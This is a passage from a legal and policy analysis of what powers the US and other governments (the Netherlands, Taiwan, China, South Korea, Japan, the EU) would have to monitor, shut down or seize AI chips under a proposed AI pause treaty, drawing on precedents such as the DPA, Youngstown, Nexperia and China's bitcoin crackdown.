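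Under the 1998 Act, people convicted of chemical weapons offences forfeit the property they used to commit them. A similar rule for AI would let the government take hidden chips without paying for them, and would fill a gap in both versions of the MIRI text on how to punish companies. The Act also lets owners sue the United States for compensation if an OPCW inspector's actions amount to a taking of their property. An AI company would want the same protection against a Chinese inspector who passed its training code to a competitor.

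Other parts of the Act would fit a pause treaty badly. For example, the President may refuse any inspection that he thinks might threaten national security. Congress would probably want that exception again, and if China adopted it too, each government could keep inspectors out of the sites that most worried the other.

The Act was also slow to take effect. Congress passed it 18 months after the Convention entered into force, and the Commerce Department issued its main regulations at the end of 1999. OPCW inspectors first visited private American plants in 2000. To meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline, Congress would have to pass the statute and the agencies would have to write their regulations before the treaty entered into force.

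### What the Defense Production Act allows

If Congress had passed no new law, the government would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which gives the President authority over private industry for national defence. The Biden administration used the Act's Title VII power to gather information to make AI companies report on training, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a model), according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

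Biden's order also covered the owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but the statute behind it remains. A government could use that statute to start a register of large sites before any treaty, but would have to lower the old reporting threshold by a factor of about 6,000 to match MIRI's.

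Title I of the DPA contains the stronger powers. The President can require a company to fill defence orders before others, and agencies routinely use this power. He can also make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. The government has barely used that power since, according to the former military judge James Baker, whose work Rozenshtein cites.

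A pause order would have to rest on the allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA). Government lawyers could argue that a rule reserving computing power for hospitals, banks and the armed forces, with none for frontier training, allocates a scarce resource much as the Korean War rules allocated copper. An order to switch everything off is harder to defend, because it allocates the chips to nobody. Judges might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic importance.

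To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). AI chips might well qualify as scarce, but the finding concerns a shortage of supplies for defence, while a pause treaty responds to a danger from using the chips at all.

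Wilfully disobeying a Title I order carries a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. These penalties would not deter a large company, so the government would have to ask a court for an injunction to force it to comply. The DPA bars customers from claiming damages for contracts that a company broke in order to obey. A cloud company that stopped renting chips to an AI laboratory would need that protection.

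#### The threat against Anthropic in February 2026

The government came close to using Title I against an AI company in early 2026. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had until Friday to give the military unrestricted use of its Claude models. If it refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the DPA to make it adapt its model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic did not want its models used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

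Rozenshtein thought the outcome would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, the statute's broad wording on allocation slightly favoured the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, it would be demanding a new product, which the statute does not clearly allow. He added that forced retraining might violate the First Amendment if courts regard training as expression. AI companies could try a similar argument against a ban on training, and researchers would have a stronger one against the MIRI draft's restrictions on research.

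Courthouse News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts called such a use of the Act unprecedented. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label, and Anthropic challenged it in court. The dispute was about compelled use, because the government wanted more from a model than its maker would allow. Nobody has tested whether the Act's wording would also support ordering a company to do less.

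#### An act that keeps expiring

The DPA is also temporary. It lapsed for some weeks in late 2025, and most of its powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A stopgap budget law now funds the government until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the DPA, probably to the same date. The Act was still in use on 22 October, when Trump invoked it to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A pause that relied on the DPA could lose its legal basis whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

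Congress may also narrow the Act. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend it to 2031 but confine the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That may not be much of an obstacle, since presidents often declare national emergencies. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would be a greater one. It would limit control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days, while Scher and colleagues expect that a pause might have to last decades.

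### Emergency powers, plant seizure and purchase

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the President has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can investigate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If a Chinese company owned chips in a Virginia data centre, the Treasury could freeze them the same day. There is no obvious foreign interest in chips that Amazon owns and rents to Americans. Government lawyers could point to Amazon's foreign shareholders, but on that reasoning the Act would cover nearly every listed American company. Courts have recently been wary of broad readings, and in early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump had imposed under the Act.

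A freeze under IEEPA does not change who owns the property. Since 2001 the law has also let the President confiscate property, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreigners who took part in or supported the hostilities. He could not use this power against Microsoft, or against Alibaba in peacetime.

The Selective Service laws, best known for conscription, also let the President seize a company's factory if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. The President may have the plant run until the order is complete, while the owner keeps title and receives fair compensation. This power could be used against a chipmaker that refused to supply the military, but it is of little use for a pause, because it exists to keep plants producing.

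Eminent domain, which the commentary to the MIRI draft mentions, does transfer ownership. Congress must authorise the purchase and provide the money. Under a procedure dating from 1931, title passes as soon as the government files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price with a court, which would be fast enough for a data centre. But the general federal statutes cover land and buildings, while the chips inside are movable property and often belong to a different company from the building, so Congress would have to expressly authorise taking them.

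### How export law shut down two AI models

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was the closest the US government has come to switching off frontier AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

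In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relied on a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use Anthropic's models.

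#### The legal basis

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence.

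Both grounds can be challenged. People who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access within the export rules, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, and Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian even though Canada is not one of them.

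The procedure was disputed too. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

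The two sides also disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, claimed a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face but thought Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government wanted to switch models on and off. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

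#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Because the order no longer exists, the case may end without a ruling on that question.

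In practice this order forced a shutdown, but it is a limited precedent for controlling hardware. Anthropic could go on using the same chips for its other models, and it could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check its users' nationality. Export law does not generally prohibit an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff. The department could slow a laboratory down by restricting foreign employees' access to controlled technology, since many AI researchers are foreigners, but this would not stop the training.

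The government has sometimes obtained a delay without ordering one. OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A handful of laboratories that want government contracts and quick approvals may well comply with such requests. A treaty on clusters of 17 chips would involve thousands of owners, many of whom want nothing from the government and would ask what law required them to comply.

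| Existing power | Monitoring | Shutdown order | Compelled use | Transfer of ownership | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, through compulsory reports | Doubtful; limits on use are more defensible | Yes, for existing products | No | Commerce, Defense |
| IEEPA | Yes, if there is a foreign interest | Yes, if there is a foreign interest | Doubtful | Only from foreign enemies during hostilities or after an attack | Treasury |
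| Export controls | Records and checks on exports | Only for exports and access by foreigners | No | Only of illegally exported goods | Commerce |
| Selective Service laws | No | No | Yes, for military orders | No; temporary possession | Whichever agency the President chooses |
| Eminent domain | Only as the new owner | Only as the new owner | Only as the new owner | Yes, for payment | Justice and the agency that buys |

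### Could the President act without Congress?

A president who wanted to stop a training run quickly might claim that the Constitution itself gave him enough authority. Harry Truman made this claim on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. The companies' own executives continued to run the mills, now on behalf of the government. Truman argued that the army needed steel and that his powers as President and commander-in-chief allowed him to keep the mills running.

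The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which made the President's power depend on what Congress had done. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. When the President acts against the will of Congress, he has only the powers the Constitution gives him alone.

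At the time, the Selective Service law and the original Title II of the DPA both allowed the government to take over property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Congress let Title II, which had allowed the President to requisition property, expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A president who seized data centres today would therefore have less statutory support than Truman had, and opposing lawyers would argue that Congress had deliberately taken the power away.

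A treaty alone would help the president only a little. Senate consent would show that two-thirds of the senators wanted a pause, but in *Medellín* the Supreme Court applied Jackson's scheme and held that a president could not turn a treaty of this kind into domestic law on his own. If Congress passed an implementing statute, the president's legal case for the same seizure would be strong.

Truman nevertheless held the mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled, because an appeals court had suspended a lower court's order to return them. Switching off a data centre takes minutes, so in an emergency a president could stop a dangerous training run and defend the order afterwards, with a fair chance that it would stay in force for weeks. That might be enough to deal with one company, but it would not support a treaty, because China would want assurance that American judges could not reopen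 the data centres two months later.

### When the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Owners normally bring these claims in the Court of Federal Claims, and a standing fund pays the judgments. A valid claim for compensation does not usually stop the government's action. The steel companies got their mills back because Truman had lacked the authority to seize them. A clear statute would therefore prevent courts from blocking a pause order for lack of authority, and owners would be left to argue mainly about money.

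#### Possession costs more than prohibition

Two cases from the Second World War show when courts have required the government to compensate owners. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* that it had to compensate an owner for losses while the government was in control. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court denied the gold companies compensation, stressing that the government had neither occupied the mines nor used their equipment.

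An order to switch off AI chips resembles the closure of the gold mines. In 1988 a federal appeals court also refused compensation to the owners of a plant in South Carolina for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. The plant had never opened because the Carter administration turned against commercial reprocessing, fearing that it would spread nuclear weapons.

When the government only restricts the use of property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. Owners of land that loses all its economic value are generally entitled to compensation. Owners of movable goods have a weaker claim, since the Supreme Court remarked in 1992 that they should expect new regulations to sometimes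 make such property worthless. A company that bought chips after governments had begun to negotiate a pause would find it especially hard to argue that it hadn't expected the rule.

Owners who could still run existing models would probably not win compensation, because they would lose some income but keep a working business. An owner whose chips had to stay off because inspectors could not verify their use would have a stronger claim, though *Central Eureka* would still be a precedent against it.

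A court might treat a long shutdown of chips as permanent, even if the law called it a temporary pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would regain its value when the ban ended. But chips do not regain their value, and a five-year shutdown would destroy the whole commercial life of a chip that is useful for five years.

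#### Inspectors, secrets and surrender

Owners could bring a separate claim over resident inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections, and accepted that the government may require access as a condition of a permit. Congress could therefore require a licence to run a large cluster and make inspections a condition of it. The outcome would still be uncertain, because foreign officials who live on site and can veto a training run are much more intrusive than a visiting fire inspector.

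Trade secrets count as property too. In 1984, in a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed a company's secrets after promising to keep them confidential. Companies could bring similar claims over the data that the MIRI draft would pass to Beijing. These claims could be larger than those for hardware, because a model's training method may be worth more than the chips it ran on.

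The government would almost certainly have to pay if it took the chips away. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the duty to compensate applies to movable goods as well as land. That duty would cover chips that the government requisitioned and those it surrendered under the treaty's withdrawal clause. It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation for forcing an owner to move chips to another company's data centre. If the owner kept title and could use the chips remotely, a court might award compensation only for the cost of the move and the loss of control, or award nothing.

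#### The bill for a million chips

Just compensation normally means market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It excludes the profits the owner hoped to make. At the MIRI draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the calculation for a million chips is

1,000,000 × $500,000 / 16 = $31.25 billion.

This sum is large for a federal programme but small compared with the industry's spending. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. A million H100s at the 2025 price would cost about 4% of that, or 16 days of the four companies' planned spending.

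The price would fall as the chips aged. If they lost value evenly over five years, chips bought in 2025 and taken in 2027 would be worth 60% of their original price, or $18.75 billion for a million chips. The treaty would lower the market price further, because few people would want a chip they could not freely use. Owners would argue for the price before the treaty, with some support, because courts usually disregard changes in value caused by the public project for which the government takes the property.

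A million chips would also be only a small part of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would cost more than $630 billion at the full 2025 price of an H100. However, many of those chips are outside the United States, and newer ones cost more than an H100. The figure leaves out buildings, power equipment and long-term electricity contracts. Congress could avoid most of this expense by leaving the chips with their owners and regulating their use, as Article V mainly does. Foreign investors might bring further claims under investment treaties.

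### What Congress and the agencies would have to add

In 2026 Congress was working on narrower powers than a pause would need. The Remote Access Security Act could stop a Chinese company, but not an American one, from renting chips in Texas, and the Chip Security Act deals only with tracking. Neither bill would let an agency switch off chips that Americans own and use.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme and bar them from releasing a model without complying. The department would also have to propose options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. But the bill would regulate models rather than hardware, and its ban on release would not stop a company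 from training a model. The pause that Representative Ansari has called for would likewise need a statute giving some agency authority over the hardware.

It is unclear which existing powers the administration would use in another case like Anthropic's. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026) asked which legal authorities the administration intended to invoke to restrict AI models and which officials would decide. The letter named the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

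A statute could divide the work among agencies that already do something similar. BIS would be the natural choice to run the register and issue licences, because it administers the export rules, the industrial side of the chemical weapons law and much of the DPA's priority system. The Energy Department has laboratories with large computing clusters and long experience of securing nuclear material, so it could design the monitoring and perhaps house surrendered chips. The NSA could look for undeclared sites abroad, and the FBI would investigate hidden clusters at home. The US Marshals, who already manage property forfeited in federal court, could take custody of the chips.

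State governments have a different kind of power over data centres, because they regulate much of the electricity supply. In August 2026 Texas paused new grid connections, which delays data centres that are waiting for power but leaves those already connected running. A 2025 Texas law also requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and a breach of an AI treaty would not count as such an emergency.

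The federal government could not order Texas to use this equipment for a pause. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case about background checks on gun buyers, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not compel state officials to carry out a federal programme. The federal government could instead give orders to the data centres and private power companies, offer the states money for their help, or send its own officers to do the work.

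## Could the other governments that hold chips and fabs do the same?

Several governments have emergency laws that give them broader powers over private property than the United States has, but most wrote those laws to keep factories producing in a war or a shortage. Nearly all would need a new statute to stop a fab or a data centre for years. China's leaders would face the weakest legal limits, and foreigners would find it hardest to check what those leaders did. Taiwan's government could control TSMC but could not easily sign a treaty. The Dutch government took charge of major decisions at a chipmaker in 2025, and within weeks the company lost control of its Chinese factories.

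### The Netherlands and ASML

Dutch export law gives the government strong control over new EUV machines but much weaker control over machines already in use. ASML needs a licence from the minister for foreign trade to send an EUV machine outside the European Union. It has never delivered one to China, because the government let a licence lapse in 2019. Since September 2023, a national regulation has also covered ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses light of a longer wavelength. Shortly before 2024, the government partly revoked a licence for DUV machines that Chinese customers had ordered. According to PauseAI, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinate such restrictions under an unpublished agreement.

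An export licence controls only what crosses the border. If the Netherlands joined a pause treaty, it could immediately stop ASML from sending TSMC new machines and any spare parts or software on the control list. TSMC would still own the machines it had bought and could keep running them. ASML may be able to disable them remotely, but export law gives the minister no clear authority to make a Dutch company shut down a customer's property in Taiwan, and TSMC could sue ASML for the damage. The Dutch parliament could order the shutdown and protect ASML from such claims, though a Taiwanese court might ignore that protection.

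### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia has its head office in Nijmegen and sells more than 110 billion simple chips a year, such as diodes and transistors. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020. The United States put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, the US government extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted firms, which included Nexperia, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025).

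The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had ever used. He believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. European carmakers depend on Nexperia's chips, and Karremans feared they would be unable to get them in an emergency.

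For a year, Nexperia would need the Dutch government's permission to relocate parts of the business, dismiss executives or make other major changes. The minister could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production continued, and the state did not buy shares or send managers to run the factories.

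The Act defines goods broadly, as all property, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible (Staatsblad, the Dutch law gazette, 1952). Under Article 2, any minister who thinks it necessary can order a holder of goods to keep them in place, preserve them, or not consume or process them, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), notes that the Act does not explicitly give ministers the power to reverse company decisions and sets no further criteria for using the Act, which leaves the minister a great deal of discretion.

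A Dutch minister could probably use Article 2 to keep AI chips in their racks for a few months. An order to stop training would be harder to defend, because the Act is meant to keep goods available for a war or a similar emergency. A separate law, the Requisition Act of 1962, lets the state take ownership or use of property. If the state takes movable goods, it must pay the owner their value plus any further loss that is direct and unavoidable, under the rules in Staatsblad (1966).

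#### What the court did

Nexperia's other directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. In October 2025 the Chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The judges' main concerns were that Nexperia had placed very large orders with a struggling Chinese wafer maker in which Zhang had a stake, and that it had broken promises to the Dutch state about its governance.

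The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the court case "completely separate" from the minister's order. The two were legally separate, but Karremans told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that the state had joined the case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests, because the court's measures would further reduce the risk he wanted to avert. The court's measures took more from the owner than his order did, and they have lasted much longer.

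In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal kept them in place and ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management. Its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, stresses that the shares still belong to Yuching, the holding company through which Wingtech owns Nexperia. Yuching has temporarily lost its voting majority.

#### How China responded

On 4 October 2025, four days after the order, China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain components, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

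Washington and Beijing agreed that exports would resume and announced this on 1 November. The United States then suspended its 50% rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, fifty days after issuing it. He did not revoke it, as Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) notes, and Nexperia still had to report any transfer of production resources or knowledge between its sites.

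Nexperia did not get its Chinese operations back. Managers there had stopped following instructions from the Nijmegen headquarters in October 2025, and Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its financial statements and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, more than half its annual revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The Chinese operations turned to local wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant.

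#### Two courts with opposite orders

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies claim damages from people who help carry out discriminatory foreign measures. In August the court froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until 2029, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reported. On 2 November the court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day.

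Nine days later the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in China and not to enforce the Chinese court's November order. Wingtech could face penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The company says that it will appeal and that the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

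The court-appointed managers have proposed splitting Nexperia, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese operations and outside investors taking a majority of the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation and refused, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* reported in November that the managers also want to find out whether investors would buy a stake.

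No one can know whether Zhang would have stripped the European factories if Karremans had waited. The business outside China is still profitable. But Karremans wanted to secure Europe's supply of chips, and his intervention cut Nexperia off from the plant that had shipped most of them.

The main difference from a pause treaty that China had joined is that the Dutch government acted without the consent of China, the owner's home state. If China had agreed, it would have had little reason to stop exports, and the managers in Dongguan would have had no government supporting them. A government that takes control of a foreign-owned fab or data centre without the home state's consent should expect that state to retaliate against whatever it can reach. The owner may also sue the company's staff, as Wingtech did with the three executives.

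### Taiwan could control TSMC but not easily sign

Taiwan's economics ministry licenses exports of strategic technology under the Foreign Trade Act. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of customers that Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply. The government owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on its board, which gives it influence but not control. It also owns Taipower, the utility that supplies most of the electricity for TSMC's fabs.

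The law on stopping production is weaker. Taiwan's mobilisation law lets the authorities requisition goods and facilities, but only after the President has issued an emergency decree in response to war or another grave danger. The legislature must confirm the decree within ten days. These powers might support a short closure, but a production cap lasting years would need its own statute.

Such a statute would meet strong opposition. TSMC is Taiwan's most valuable company, and many Taiwanese believe the world's need for its chips helps deter a Chinese attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. A treaty that cut demand for AI chips would weaken that protection, if it exists.

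#### The nuclear precedent

Taiwan's government ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, a year before the United Nations transferred China's seat to the government in Beijing. Beijing calls that ratification void, and most governments do not count Taiwan as a party, but the United States still treats Taiwan as bound by the treaty. The IAEA excluded Taiwan in December 1971, but that same month it reached an agreement with Taiwan and the United States that kept inspections going.

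This arrangement has worked in large part because the United States has leverage over Taiwan. It supplied Taiwan's power reactors and their fuel, and could have cut off that supply. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist told the CIA about secret nuclear weapons research, the United States made Taiwan close a research reactor that could have produced plutonium. The United States has similar leverage over TSMC, which depends on orders from Nvidia and on American chipmaking equipment.

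A chip agreement could follow the same form. Taiwan and the United States would sign through the unofficial offices that serve as their embassies, and the treaty's technical staff would be the third party. Taiwan's legislature would copy the treaty's duties into national law, as it did in 2009 with two UN human rights treaties that Taiwan could not join. Taiwan could also take part under another name. It has belonged to the World Trade Organization since 2002 as a "separate customs territory", alongside China, although its application took twelve years.

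It would be harder to agree on who inspects the fabs than on who signs the treaty. The MIRI draft provides for Chinese inspectors, and Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to let them into TSMC's fabs, both for military reasons and because they could help SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, learn how those fabs work. Taiwan might accept Japanese or European inspectors, but China would then have to rely on their reports for the most important fabs in the world.

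### China has the power, but outsiders would have to check its use

The Chinese constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, with compensation. The civil code allows officials to requisition property in an emergency and requires them to return it afterwards. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 applies once the leadership has declared mobilisation because of a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity or security. The authorities can then requisition equipment, sites and other civilian resources, but must compensate the owners for direct losses. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission direct mobilisation.

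None of these laws clearly covers a long peacetime shutdown of AI chips, but the Communist Party controls the legislature, which could quickly pass one that does. Chinese courts are also unlikely to overturn a decision by the central leadership, so a cloud company could not expect to win the kind of case that returned the American steel mills to their owners in 1952.

The state also has influence inside companies. State-backed investors are among SMIC's largest shareholders, and the state holds 1% stakes with board seats in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. Huawei says its employees own the company, but it works closely with the government on chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities had ordered state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips, so that they would use Chinese ones instead. The government could order chips removed under a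 treaty in the same way.

#### The bitcoin shutdown of 2021

The Chinese government has already closed a large industry that ran on specialised chips. Bitcoin miners earn cryptocurrency by running machines that do one kind of calculation, and in early 2021 China had more of these machines than any other country. In May the central government announced a crackdown. Provinces ordered the mines to close, officials in Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying them, and no owner stopped the campaign in court.

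Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from more than 40% in May to almost nothing in July. By September it was back to about 22%. Some owners had shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, while others had resumed mining in secret. The estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the share probably never reached zero.

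The campaign shows that Beijing can close large, known sites in weeks, but that hidden ones can survive. Local officials' interests often differ from Beijing's. During the Covid outbreak in February 2020, the city of Dali used emergency powers to requisition masks bound for Chongqing, and higher authorities punished the officials responsible. A city that had paid for an AI data centre might also put its own interests first and be slow to give up the chips.

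#### What foreigners could verify

Chinese law would initially obstruct inspectors. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and the counter-espionage law is broad enough to worry anyone who copies technical records. Beijing would have to exempt the treaty's inspectors from these laws. It has accepted foreign inspectors before, including for hundreds of OPCW inspections.

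American export officials have had more mixed results checking whether Chinese buyers use American technology as promised. China's commerce ministry has to arrange the visits, and it used to delay many of them. In October 2022 the US government warned that companies it could not check within set deadlines would face tighter restrictions. Two months later it removed about 25 Chinese companies from a warning list after completing the checks. China cooperated once delays could lead to tighter restrictions, and a treaty would need a similar penalty for late inspections.

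If the Chinese government decided to hide a cluster, the operator, the grid company and the police would probably all give the same account. An employee who wanted to expose the cluster would need a safe way to reach someone abroad.

### South Korea, Japan, the EU and Britain

South Korea's trade ministry licenses exports of high-bandwidth memory technology and other strategic goods. The government can also direct domestic production for up to five months under a price stabilisation law. In 2020 it used this law to make mask manufacturers sell 50%, and later 80%, of their output through public channels. But the law covers shortages and price surges, so the government would need a new one to make SK Hynix and Samsung produce less. Both companies also own memory fabs in China, where South Korean officials could not enforce an order.

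Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry controls exports of chipmaking equipment and materials under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened licensing for photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers found other sources, South Korea developed domestic ones, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Japan's leverage from materials may therefore weaken over a few years. The state has more direct control over one supplier, the photoresist maker JSR, which a state-backed fund bought in 2024.

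The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over AI models rather than the chips that run them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not use it to stop a training run.

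The EU's Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission some power over chip factories. If member states declare a supply crisis, the Commission can make some chipmakers, mainly those that have accepted a special status or public money, fill priority orders. Member states did not declare a crisis during the Nexperia shortage. Like the American Defense Production Act, the Chips Act helps a government obtain chips but offers little to one that wants fewer of them.

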